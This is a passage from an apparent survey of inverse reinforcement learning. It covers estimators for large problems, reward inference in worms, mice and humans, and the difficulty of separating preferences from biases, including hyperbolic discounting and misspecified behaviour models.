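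This study's predictions have stronger support than a fit to past behaviour. According to Rawat and Rust, a model estimated on a control group accurately predicted how a treatment group changed its behaviour in a field experiment. The assumption that quitting is worth zero in every state could still fail in other uses. Someone who abandons one story may start another on the same platform, so quitting is worth more when the alternatives are good. The model's predictions would therefore be wrong for a change that also made the competing stories free.

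### Known reward, unknown beliefs

Rust's method and the others above assume *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent believes the true probabilities of what will happen next. If Zurcher overestimated how quickly his buses accumulated miles, the model would attribute the effect of this mistake on his choices to his costs, and so estimate those costs incorrectly.

Researchers can also assume the reward and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis serves by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, who took the reward as known, with 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. They used the choice of where to serve to infer what each player believed about the chances of winning, which also required limiting the form these beliefs could take. They concluded that the players served less well than they could have because their beliefs were distorted. An analyst who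 assumed correct beliefs and inferred the reward instead would have had to explain the same serves by an odd preference, such as a liking for one side of the court.

### Estimators for large problems

When a state is something like the text of a chapter, the dynamics are hard to write down because nobody knows how to list the probabilities of every possible next chapter. Many recent methods instead learn directly from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state.

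Squared error can penalise a correct Q-value. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with equal probability. Ignoring immediate rewards and discounting, its correct Q-value is 5. The value of the state reached always differs from this by 5, so each recorded transition gives a squared error of 25 even though the Q-value is right. A program that minimises squared errors can reduce them by estimating the two next states' values as closer together than they are. Kang shows that a single recorded transition gives the right answer on average, but that squaring the error adds a penalty for this chance variation.

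GLADIUS, introduced by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain in 2025, corrects for the penalty with two neural networks. One estimates the Q-values and the other the average value of the next state. Comparing the second network's estimate with the recorded next states shows how much of the squared error is due to chance, and the program subtracts that part. It trains the Q-network to make the observed choices probable while keeping the corrected error small. The reward is then the Q-value minus γ times the average next value. The method still needs an action with a known reward. Rawat and Rust report that its error provably shrinks towards zero as training and data increase, if the networks can represent the true functions. No earlier method that minimises this kind of error had such a guarantee.

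Methods that estimate the reward without a model of the dynamics still assume rational expectations. Predicting what would happen if the dynamics changed also requires a model of the new dynamics, however well the analyst knows the reward.

GenPQR, the two-stage method of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, is more modular. Its first stage, which supplies the log-probability reward, can be any model that reproduces the observed behaviour, including a behavioural clone or the output of Ho and Ermon's method. A researcher can therefore estimate preferences from a policy that someone else trained purely for imitation. If she changes the assumption that singles out one reward, she repeats only the second stage, the regression.

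The paper compares GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on many examples of the action whose reward is known. In simulations with 200 recorded trajectories where that action was rare, the average squared error in the reward was 0.91 for GenPQR and 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 40 possible actions and 2,500 trajectories, GenPQR's error stayed below 0.5 while DeepPQR's rose above 4. The researchers knew the true reward in these tests because they had written it.

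GenPQR can also replace the assumption about one action with data. In medicine, one set of records might show which treatments doctors chose, and another might show how patients fared but not how they were treated. The second set gives the average reward in each state, which is enough to determine a single reward function. In a simulated version with 20 actions and 5,000 outcome trajectories, the error was 0.21, compared with 0.44 when GenPQR used only the known action.

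The first stage has to imitate the expert more accurately than a robot would need to. A clone that takes some harmless action 0.1% of the time, when the expert takes it 1% of the time, will perform almost as well as the expert. But the logarithms of these two probabilities differ by 2.3, and that error carries over directly into the log-probability reward. The guarantees for GenPQR therefore weaken as the rarest action becomes less probable. An expert who almost never varies is easy to copy, but their choices give little evidence of how much worse the other actions would have been.

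## Inferring what animals and people pursue in experiments

Biologists can build the maze, decide when the animal last ate and disable one of its senses, whereas economists usually have to work with existing prices and taxes. Biologists can therefore test an inferred reward by intervening, but many studies only check whether the reward predicts more of the same behaviour.

### From a recording to a reward

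In a laboratory study, the researcher starts with a recording of an animal's movements and then chooses the states. These should include whatever the animal can sense or remember but not details visible only in the recording, since the animal can't act on information it doesn't have. The researcher also decides whether the reward is a weighted sum of a few features or has a separate value for every state, which takes more data to estimate. She then looks for the reward that makes the recorded moves most probable, usually under the softmax rule.

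A model's good fit means little unless it is compared with alternatives, which might have a simpler reward, different states or no reward at all. Researchers typically fit several models to 80% of the recordings and compare their predictions on the other 20%. The usual score is the average logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to each move the animal made. With four possible moves, random guessing scores log ¼ = −1.39 and perfect prediction scores 0.

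### Worms on a temperature gradient

*Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, remembers the temperature at which it was living. On a surface that is warmer at one end, it moves towards that temperature if it had food there and away from it if it starved. Biologists had long known this, but they did not know how the worm steers.

Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018), in *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate with a temperature gradient and tracked them for an hour. The worms had lived at 20°C, and the centre of the plate was at 17, 20 or 23°C. The state consisted of the current temperature and its rate of change. It left out the worm's position on the plate, which a worm cannot know.

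A moving worm can't turn instantly, so part of its path comes from inertia. The model therefore begins with p(s′ | s), the probabilities of the next state if the worm simply kept going with some random wobble. Departing from this coasting has a cost, and the worm balances the cost against the reward it expects. Its best strategy is then

π(s′ | s) ∝ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

where v(s′) is the value of the next state. If a coasting worm were equally likely to become warmer or cooler, but real worms became warmer 73% of the time, the warmer state would be worth 1 more than the cooler one. The reward follows from the values:

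r(s) = v(s) − log Σ p(s′ | s) exp(v(s′))

This is the undiscounted soft Bellman equation, weighted by the coasting probabilities. The model assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which rules out shaping. It also assumes the coasting probabilities, and treats any regular departure from them as purposeful.

For fed worms, the most valuable state was a steady 20°C. They favoured warming below that temperature and cooling above it. They also tended to stay at a constant temperature, whatever it was. This fits an older observation that worms on a plate with a round temperature gradient circle along lines of equal temperature.

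Yamaguchi and colleagues checked these findings in several ways. A model that used both parts of the state predicted held-out movements better than one that used temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Most of 100 simulated worms that followed the inferred strategy ended up near 20°C. Both patterns were also stronger in the real recordings than in 1,000 shuffled versions. However, the model covers only gentle changes of direction, and the inferred values were unrelated to how often the worms turned sharply.

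The researchers then applied the method to starved worms and to fed worms in which they had destroyed one of three types of nerve cell. AFD and AWC cells respond to changes in temperature, and ASI cells respond to chemicals.

| Worms | Where they went | Inferred value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fed | Gathered at 20°C | Highest at a steady 20°C, with warming favoured below it and cooling above it |
| Starved | Spread out, mainly over cooler areas | Lower at 20°C than around it, with a constant temperature still favoured |
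| Fed, without AFD cells | Moved towards the cold | Rises as the temperature falls, whatever the rate of change |
| Fed, without AWC cells | Gathered at 20°C | Like that of ordinary fed worms |
| Fed, without ASI cells | Gathered at 20°C | Like that of ordinary fed worms |

Fed worms used both the temperature and its rate of change to reach 20°C, whereas starved worms used only the temperature to leave it. Destroying the AFD cells removed exactly the part of the strategy that depends on warming and cooling, which supports this account of the fed worms. AWC cells also sense these changes, but the worms could still use the strategy without them.

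However, Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a new value function to each group. To test the first function fully, they would have needed to use it to predict how the other groups would move.

### Mice whose goals change

The worm study assumed that each group had one fixed reward. Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, note the same assumption in studies of rats, pigeons and shearwaters. The assumption works badly for a thirsty mouse, because if the reward were always highest at the water, a mouse that got there would have no reason to leave.

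*Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior* (Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, 2022) uses Rosenberg and colleagues' recordings of mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. Two groups of ten mice were free to explore it for seven hours. One group was short of water and had a water port at one of the dead ends, while the other was not thirsty and had no access to the port.

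Ashwood and colleagues represented the reward at time t as

rₜ(s) = Σ αₖ,ₜ uₖ(s)

Each uₖ is a "goal map" that gives every location a reward, and αₖ,ₜ is the weight of that map at time t. The weights can change only gradually. For a run of 20 one-second steps, the program has to estimate 294 numbers for two maps and their weights, compared with 2,540 for a separate reward for every location and second.

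A clustering program selected runs that followed a similar course, 200 from the thirsty mice and 207 from the others. For the thirsty mice, the method found one map with a high reward at the water port and another with a high reward at the entrance, which served as home. The port was more rewarding for about six seconds, and then home became more rewarding. The other mice also had a home map, but their second map rewarded many places across the labyrinth and made home unattractive. In both groups, the method, which lets the reward change over time, predicted held-out runs far better than two methods with a fixed reward.

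Ashwood and colleagues attribute the thirsty mice's change of goal to satiation and fatigue. However, the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds, so a mouse that had just drunk had nothing to gain by staying, even if it was still thirsty. If the state had included the time since the last drink, a fixed reward might have explained the same runs. A researcher could test this by letting the port refill immediately. A mouse that had lost interest in water would still leave, but one that had left only because the port was empty would stay and drink.

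Later methods modeled switches between separate goals instead of gradual change. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) found that thirsty mice switched from a "thirsty" intention to a "tired" one, while the other mice switched between "exploring" and "tired". The researchers chose these names after looking at where each inferred policy led.

Ke and colleagues' method, SWIRL, also takes the mouse's history into account in two ways. The reward can depend on the mouse's previous location as well as its current one, and the chance of switching goals depends on where the mouse is. The program starts with a guess at the reward for each goal and calculates how probable each goal is at every step of the recording. It then refits each reward, giving most weight to the steps where that goal is probable, and repeats both calculations until the results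 barely change. In a simulation where Ke and colleagues knew the true rewards, only the version with both kinds of history recovered them accurately.

Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to the thirsty mice without selecting similar runs. They used 238 stretches of 500 steps each, compared with stretches of about 20 steps in the earlier studies. Both kinds of history improved the predictions on held-out data. The program found three goals, which they called water, home and exploration, without information about where the port or the entrance was. When a mouse was exploring, arriving at the port had a reward of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once it was there, leaving had a reward of 1.0 and staying only 0.4, which makes sense if the port is empty after a drink.

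*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) replaced SWIRL's fixed memory of one previous location with a small neural network that can carry information from the whole run. On the same 238 stretches, the new model scored −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, which means it gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of 52% instead of 48%. This comparison may overstate the improvement, because the network's input at each step includes the move the mouse makes at that step. The network can therefore select a goal that suits the move before the model calculates how probable the move was.

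Letting the reward depend on history did not improve predictions in every experiment. Ke and colleagues also analysed 159 recordings of mice wandering in an empty arena, each 300 steps long. The state was the mouse's current behaviour, such as grooming or sniffing, and the action was what it did next. Here, letting the reward depend on the previous behaviour made the predictions worse. One possible reason is that the researchers had merged consecutive repeats of the same behaviour into one step, which removed information about how long each behaviour lasted.

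Mice may also change their goals as they gain experience. In *Inferring the evolving objectives that organize animal behavior*, Jha, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied mice catching crickets and mice learning a labyrinth with cues. The cricket hunters switched between a few objectives during each trial, and the inferred rewards of the labyrinth mice changed as they learned. The models predicted held-out actions in both experiments and could generate long stretches of realistic behaviour.

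### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

A mouse learning a labyrinth may change its route because its goals have changed or because it has learned where the passages lead. A method that assumes rational expectations attributes any such change to the reward. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) describes a method of the same name that drops this assumption. It treats the animal as acting rationally given its beliefs, which may be wrong.

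Suppose a rat has emptied a feeding box that refills at random, and walks back to check it as soon as the expected value of the food exceeds the effort of the walk. The rat goes back after seven minutes. It may believe the box has a 10% chance of refilling each minute and value the food at twice the effort. It would then go back once the box was more than 50% likely to be full, which first happens at seven minutes. But the rat would also wait seven minutes if it believed the chance was 20% a minute and valued the food at 1.33 times the effort.

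A researcher can tell these explanations apart by cutting the portion by a quarter, which reduces the food's value to the rat by the same fraction. If the rat believes the chance is 10%, it will now wait 11 minutes. If it believes the chance is 20%, it will stop going, because even a full box is no longer worth the walk.

Inverse rational control represents such a situation as a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the agent can't see the whole state. The agent instead has a belief, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has observed and done:

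bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | observations and actions up to time t)

The agent updates its belief using its own assumptions about the dynamics, and chooses actions based on that belief. The researcher sees the actions but not the belief. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the problem as finding the most probable assumptions and rewards, together written θ, for such an agent. A solution also estimates what the agent believed at each moment.

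The 2020 version of that paper describes how to find θ. The researchers train artificial agents to act optimally under many combinations of assumptions and rewards. They then look for the combination whose agent would be most likely to produce the recorded behaviour. When they tested this on a simulated agent, they recovered both the rewards and the assumptions they had given it.

This tested the method and gave no evidence about a real animal. A real animal may also choose poorly given its beliefs, and the method could then only account for its errors by attributing to it false beliefs or odd rewards that it does not have.

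### How people infer what others want

People make inferences like these all the time. If a colleague gets up and walks towards the kitchen, you might guess that she wants coffee. The psychologists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that people do this by *inverse planning*. They imagine how somebody with each possible goal would act, then ask which goal best explains what they see. By Bayes' rule,

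P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The first factor on the right comes from a softmax planner pursuing that goal. Suppose a walker could be heading for A, B or C, and all three seem equally likely. She takes a step that has a probability of 0.6 if her goal is A, 0.3 if it is B and 0.1 if it is C. The probability that her goal is A rises to 60%. After another step with the same probabilities, it rises to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or 78%.

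In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker and colleagues showed people animations of a figure moving around a simple room with three marked goals and a wall. At various points, people rated how likely the figure was to be heading for each goal. A model in which the figure could change its goal along the way had a correlation of about 0.97 with the average ratings, compared with about 0.8 for a model with one fixed goal. A simple rule that used only the latest step did almost as well as the changing-goal model in this experiment, but clearly worse in another, where people had to judge what the figure had been heading for earlier.

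These results are about how the observers reason. The figure was a drawing, so it had no goals for them to get right.

Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, asked what people do when they want to benefit from watching somebody else. Their 43 participants watched two players choose among three slot machines, each of which could pay out any of three foods, with different probabilities. The participants saw which machine the player chose but never which food came out. They already knew the players' tastes, which were similar to their own for one player and nearly opposite for the other. In a third of the rounds, the participants chose a machine themselves, and at the end they received a food from one of these choices. The players were computer programs, though the participants believed they were people.

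The observer can do this task by imitation, keeping a score V for each machine, raising it by η(1 − V) whenever the player chooses that machine, and picking machines with high scores. The number η sets how quickly the scores change. For the player with opposite tastes, the observer can reverse the scores. The observer can instead treat each choice as evidence about what the machine gives out. If a player who loves crisps keeps choosing a machine, it probably gives out crisps, and an observer who prefers chocolate can take this into account.

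Inference explained the choices of almost every participant better than imitation, even when the imitation model could reverse its scores. Participants picked their best machine equally often after watching either player. But after watching the player with opposite tastes, they chose the middle machine less often and the worst one more often. Simply reversing the scores would not have changed how often they chose the middle machine.

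This differs slightly from how an observer of animals would use IRL. The participants knew what the players liked and had to work out what the machines delivered, whereas someone studying a rat usually knows what is behind each door and wants to know what the rat likes. But imitation and inference differ here in the same way as behavioural cloning and reward learning. Imitation gives the observer only a tendency to choose certain machines, while inference gives her knowledge of what the machines deliver, which she can combine with her own tastes.

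The result is less decisive than it looks, because the inference model was also more flexible. Collette and colleagues explain that its adjustable parameters can account for differences in how much people like their second-favourite food. The imitation model had no such parameters, and the two models' predictions differed most for the middle machine. A better test would pair familiar machines with new ones. Someone who had worked out what each machine gives could compare them immediately, but an imitator's scores only reflect how often the player preferred a machine to the others on offer at the time. Collette and colleagues point out this difference but did not run the test.

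In brain scans, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, part of the frontal lobe, rose with how much the chosen machine was worth to the player, for both players. If the region had represented the machine's worth to the participant, activity should have fallen when the player whose tastes were opposite to the participant's chose a machine that suited that player. Participants with a stronger signal for the player with opposite tastes also did better at the task (a correlation of 0.39).

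### Whether the reward is in the animal's head

A good fit shows that an animal behaves as if it were pursuing the inferred reward. The claim that something in its nervous system represents this reward and guides its choices goes further. Ng and Russell's case for IRL does not require this stronger claim. They argue, in a passage that Rawat and Rust quote, that the reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than the policy.

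There are good reasons to take the further claim seriously. Dopamine cells respond to the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, and many reinforcement learning programs calculate a similar difference. The studies of mice in the empty arena also recorded dopamine but did not use it to infer the rewards. Even so, *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found a correlation of about 0.3 between the average inferred reward and the average dopamine level. Ke and colleagues divided the recordings into five hidden goals and found correlations from 0.04 to 0.48.

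These correlations are modest, and even the highest means that the inferred reward accounts for only about 23% of the variation in dopamine. They may also have a simpler explanation. An inferred reward tends to be high for actions that the animal often takes, so if dopamine is also high during common actions, the two will be correlated whether or not the brain represents this reward. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the inferred reward predicts dopamine better than action frequencies do.

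Ke and colleagues also found that SWIRL predicted held-out behaviour better than two models that predict the mouse's next behaviour without any reward. They concluded that learning rewards helps to explain what the mice did. But in this experiment the reward could depend on both the current behaviour and the next one, so Cao and colleagues' log-probability reward can turn either reward-free model into a reward model with identical predictions. SWIRL's advantage must therefore come from how the models were fitted to limited data or, in some versions, from the extra history, and it doesn't show that mice compute rewards.

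*Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) obtains a reward as a by-product of describing behavior. Its method first represents an animal's choices as a changing mixture of recurring patterns, then converts the mixture into a reward by subtracting the discounted value of what comes next. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* describes behavior without inferring a reward. Its models give the probability of the animal's next action but don't explain why the animal takes it, and the paper treats the idea that animals maximise an internal reward as an additional assumption.

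The worms could also manage without an internal reward. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare the fed worms' strategy to proportional-derivative control, a standard engineering method that corrects an error according to its size and how fast it is changing. A heating system can work this way without containing a reward or making plans, even though an observer could describe it as valuing a steady 20°C.

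The results from worms without AFD cells support the same conclusion. If these cells only sensed whether the worm was getting warmer, a worm without them should still prefer 20°C but be worse at finding it. Instead, the inferred preference shifted to colder temperatures. The cells may also store the memory of the preferred temperature. If they don't, the inferred reward mixes the worm's preferences with its senses.

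Sensible names can also make it easy to read too much into inferred goals. Sheng and colleagues applied their program to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. It found four "intentions", which they called approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. They take this as a sign that both biological and artificial agents switch between goals. But people, not an artificial agent, were controlling the arm, and a single reward for moving the object could explain both grasping and carrying, which are stages of one task. Adding more intentions kept improving the program's predictions, but the segments became too short to name.

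In *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning*, Geadah and Pillow (2025) studied mice learning a perceptual task from scratch. Rules resembling *policy gradients*, which directly strengthen tendencies that lead to reward, fitted the mice better than classical temporal-difference rules, which learn how valuable each situation or action is. A mouse that learns through policy gradients responds to rewards but need not store the values that an IRL program infers from its choices.

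Researchers could get better evidence by changing how much an animal values a goal without letting it learn a new route. Suppose a mouse has learned to get pellets from one port and sugar water from another. The researcher lets it drink as much sugar water as it wants in its cage, then puts it back in the maze with both ports empty. If the mouse chooses its route by what it currently wants, it should avoid the sugar port from the first run. A mouse that follows a habit should keep visiting both ports, and one that has lost its appetite for both foods should visit both less often. Moving the ports, like swapping the rooms in the rat's maze, would show whether the mouse can apply the same preference to a new layout.

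A mouse that passed these tests would have shown that it represents the outcomes and their value. Researchers would still need to find where in the brain it does so and intervene there. If a signal carries the reward of a location, artificially raising that signal whenever the mouse enters one dead end should make the mouse head there from anywhere in the labyrinth, including places where it has never received the stimulation. If the signal only strengthens recent movements, the mouse's behavior should change first at the last few turns before the dead end, then at earlier turns as it repeats the route.

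## When the observed agent makes mistakes

Most IRL methods assume that the observed agent acts roughly optimally for its own reward. People and animals often don't, and how much harm this does depends on why we observe them. For example, a driving instructor might brake too late at every junction out of habit. A car trained to drive like her also brakes late, but its owner can see the fault on a test track and correct it. A researcher who wants to know what the instructor values may conclude that she enjoys braking hard. More recordings of her driving will not correct that conclusion, because it fits everything she does.

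### Mistakes as random noise

Ramachandran and Amir's method, Bayesian IRL, treats mistakes as random noise. The observer starts with a prior P(R), the probability he gives each reward function before seeing any behaviour, and updates it with every action he sees:

P(R | actions) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

The softmax rule gives each factor after the prior, using the Q-values that R implies. Suppose β is 1 and the observer at the office window thinks jam penalties of 3 and 10 are equally likely. He sees the commuter take the motorway, then the back road, then the motorway again. The probability of this sequence is 0.83 × 0.17 × 0.83 = 0.12 if the penalty is 3, and 0.59 × 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.14 if it is 10. The probability that the penalty is 10 therefore rises from 50% to 55%. If the theory allowed no mistakes, the one trip by the back road would have ruled out both penalties.

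The prior can express general expectations, such as that most states have almost no reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that, if the agent makes no mistakes and the observer knows its whole policy, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under one such prior. They prefer to average over many reward functions, because several quite different ones are often about equally probable. Their program does this by taking a random walk through the possible reward functions, spending more time on the more probable ones.

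Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent, so a commuter who errs on Monday is no more likely to err on Tuesday. Economists make a similar assumption about the payoffs they don't observe. The method also assumes that the agent is trying to collect reward, which excludes anyone who deliberately takes a worse action to explore or teach.

Independent errors do little harm, because the best action is still the most common one. But suppose a man prefers salad to a doughnut for lunch by 1 unit of reward, yet gives in to temptation and eats the doughnut on nine days out of ten. With β = 1, the softmax rule predicts that he will choose the doughnut on only 27% of days. His ten lunches are about 7,200 times as probable if he prefers doughnuts by 2.2 units as they are under his true preference. After ten more days like these, the ratio is about 52 million, so more data makes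 the observer surer of the wrong answer. Changing β would not help, because under the softmax rule the better of two options always has a probability of at least one half.

### Giving in at the doughnut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its size. With k = 1 and steps of a day, $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23). When day 30 arrives, the person takes the $100 after all. The usual discount factor γ never causes such a reversal, because each extra day of waiting shrinks both amounts by the same proportion.

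In their main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose a doughnut gives her 10 when she eats it and −6 one step later, while a meal at the café gives her 4 and then 6. In total the café is worth 10 to her and the doughnut 4. With k = 1, her options look like this:

| Where she eats | Value at the start | Value at the door of the doughnut shop |
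| --- | --- | --- |
| Café by the direct route, 8 steps | 1.04 | 2.83 |
| Doughnut shop on that route, 6 steps | 0.68 | 7.00 |
| Another doughnut shop, 5 steps | 0.81 | – |
| Café by a longer route, 10 steps | 0.86 | – |

Alice takes the direct route because the café is the best option at the start, but at the door the doughnut is worth more than twice as much as the café. Evans and colleagues call an agent like Alice "Naive" because she expects to keep wanting what she wants now. Her friend Beth has the same preferences but is "Sophisticated", meaning that she predicts her later choices correctly. Beth knows that the direct route will end in a doughnut, worth only 0.68 to her at the start, so she takes the longer route.

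The program infers a person's preferences from her route by assigning a probability to every combination of how much she values each restaurant, which ones she believes are open, how strongly she discounts, whether she is Naive or Sophisticated, and how noisy her choices are. If Alice had just wanted a doughnut, she would have gone to the nearer shop. So unless her choices are very noisy or her beliefs are wrong, she must be Naive, and she must value the café more than the doughnut, but not by so much that she could have resisted the doughnut. If there is a closed noodle shop along Beth's detour, she may instead have been heading there without knowing that it was closed.

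In one test, the same person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three and took the long route to the café on the other. The program gave a probability of 59% that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise. When Evans and colleagues showed the three trips to 50 people, 54% said that she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is hard to distinguish from an even split. The comparison is also an indirect check, because the diner was fictional and had no real preferences to check the answers against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority for later work.

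### Why simplicity does not single out the true reward

Evans and colleagues knew which biases to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming anything about how rational the agent is. They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a reward into behaviour, including all the agent's skill and all its biases. Their argument has five steps:

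1. Behaviour depends on the planner p and the reward R together, so that p(R) = π, where π is the agent's policy. Suppose the observer knows π completely, including what the agent would do in every possible situation.
2. Very different pairs of planner and reward produce the same π. Let R be a reward of 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each state and 0 for everything else. A rational agent with reward R follows π. So does an anti-rational agent with reward −R, which always picks the action that it values least. So does an indifferent agent with a reward of 0 everywhere, whose planner produces π regardless of the reward.
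3. These three pairs are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits can be used to compute π, so its description can't be much shorter than that of π. Each of the three pairs needs only a few lines more than π.
4. The true pair has an equally simple opposite. Whatever the agent's real planner and reward are, one can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. This adds only a few symbols and leaves the behaviour unchanged.
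5. The true pair is more complicated than the three in step 2, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct account of the agent would have to include such details.

If all five steps hold, a preference for simple explanations leads the observer to one of the three empty pairs. The fifth step is the weakest, a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from biases. But even without it, the fourth step shows that an observer can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who loves her children from one who hates them and always does the opposite of what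 she wants. Both steps about short programs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could describe any chosen pair with a single symbol. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the result.

A second environment resolved the ambiguity about the rat's left turns, but it cannot rule out an anti-rational rat that hates food, because such a rat would run to the room with the food however the biologist arranged the doors. The result matters a great deal to an engineer who wants a machine to do better than the person by the person's own standards, because whatever the machine does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour makes the machine's regret at least half of the worst possible. It matters less to an engineer who only wants to copy the behaviour, which requires only π.

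### Added assumptions, other evidence and learned biases

People judge one another's motives every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few will be enough to infer the rest from data. The softmax rule is a very strong normative assumption.

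*Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) lets the analyst choose which assumptions to fix and which to estimate. For example, an analyst could fix the aim of a medical treatment and estimate how each doctor pursues it imperfectly. In the paper's model, an agent gives up some reward whenever it departs from its default choices or its default ways of forming beliefs. An analyst who estimates a high penalty for these departures can describe the doctor as inflexible, whereas ordinary IRL would have to explain the same behaviour by an odd preference. The accuracy of the estimate depends on whether the analyst has assumed the right aim.

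Evidence other than actions can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who must call or fold. She may want the money, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win, and in this round the two rewards are exact opposites. She calls. She may want the money and have judged from her cards that she would probably win, or she may want to lose and have judged from her opponent's confidence that he had the better hand. Both explanations fit her action, but they differ in the information she used to choose it. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it used the cards or the opponent's behaviour, provided the variable names meant what they seemed to. For a human player, we would first have to work out what the signals in her brain represent.

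A third option is to learn the bias along with the reward, as Evans and colleagues did. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman with nine days to write a paper. Writing it lowers her utility by 1, finishing it raises her utility by R, and each day's delay lowers her utility slightly. A rational person would write the paper on the first day or never. This woman cares about the paper but puts it off until the last day. After six days, a standard model with softmax noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring, meaning that R was less than 1. When she wrote the paper, the model attributed her behavior on all nine days to noise, and its estimate of R ended up close to its starting value. A model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

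This success depended on including the right bias among the possibilities. Steinhardt and Evans also mention a person who keeps forgetting her password and has to reset it. Models of limited information usually don't include forgetting, so an algorithm that uses one might infer that she likes resetting passwords. A more general approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, starts with a flexible planner that behaves almost like the softmax rule and then adapts it to fit a biased agent. This approach must still assume from the start that the agent is close to rational.

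### How wrong the model of behaviour can be

The observer has to assume some rule linking reward to behaviour, so it matters how wrong that rule can be before the inferred reward is useless. Skalse and Abate study this in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They suppose that the agent follows a different rule from the one the observer assumes, and that the observer has unlimited data. They then ask whether the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one or, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

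| Rule the observer assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the rule is correct |
| Softmax on ordinary Q-values | Any, as long as the best actions are the most probable and every action has some chance | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy |

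The softmax result marks the boundary between harmless noise and harmful bias. An agent can make mistakes in any pattern at all, and an observer who wants only the best policy will still find it, provided that the right action remains the most common one in every state. The man who eats doughnuts on nine days out of ten violates this condition. Assuming the wrong β leaves the ranking intact because halving β has the same effect on behaviour as halving every reward. (This does not help the observer at the office window, who already knows most of the commuter's rewards and needs β to work out the size of the remaining one.)

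None of the three rules is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. This is a practical problem because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and can rarely check it afterwards, as Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. For example, Rust's estimates of Zurcher's running costs depended heavily on the discount factor he chose.

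In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they first presumed. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B, which leads only to C. Suppose also that we add 900 to any reward for the step from A to B and subtract 1,000 for the step from B to C. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel at A, since 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so an observer who assumes 0.9 cannot tell the new reward from the old one. But if the agent's discount factor is really 0.91, the detour is worth 10 less under the new reward, which may be enough to change which route is better. Scaling up both changes makes this difference larger, so even a tiny error in the discount factor can matter.

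Skalse and Abate measure the error in the inferred reward using a distance that is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart. They show that with any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. Small errors in the measured choice probabilities can be even worse. A reward close to zero and its negative both produce nearly random softmax behaviour, so a slight error can lead the observer to mistake one for the other. Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because adding the same large shaping term to both makes them large without changing what the agent does.

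These are worst cases, and a single reward can defeat a guarantee even if the method would work well for most others. The altered reward in the detour example contains two huge amounts that almost cancel, so an observer with good reason to expect modest rewards would reject it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might remove such cases, but the observer then has to be sure that the true reward meets the restriction.

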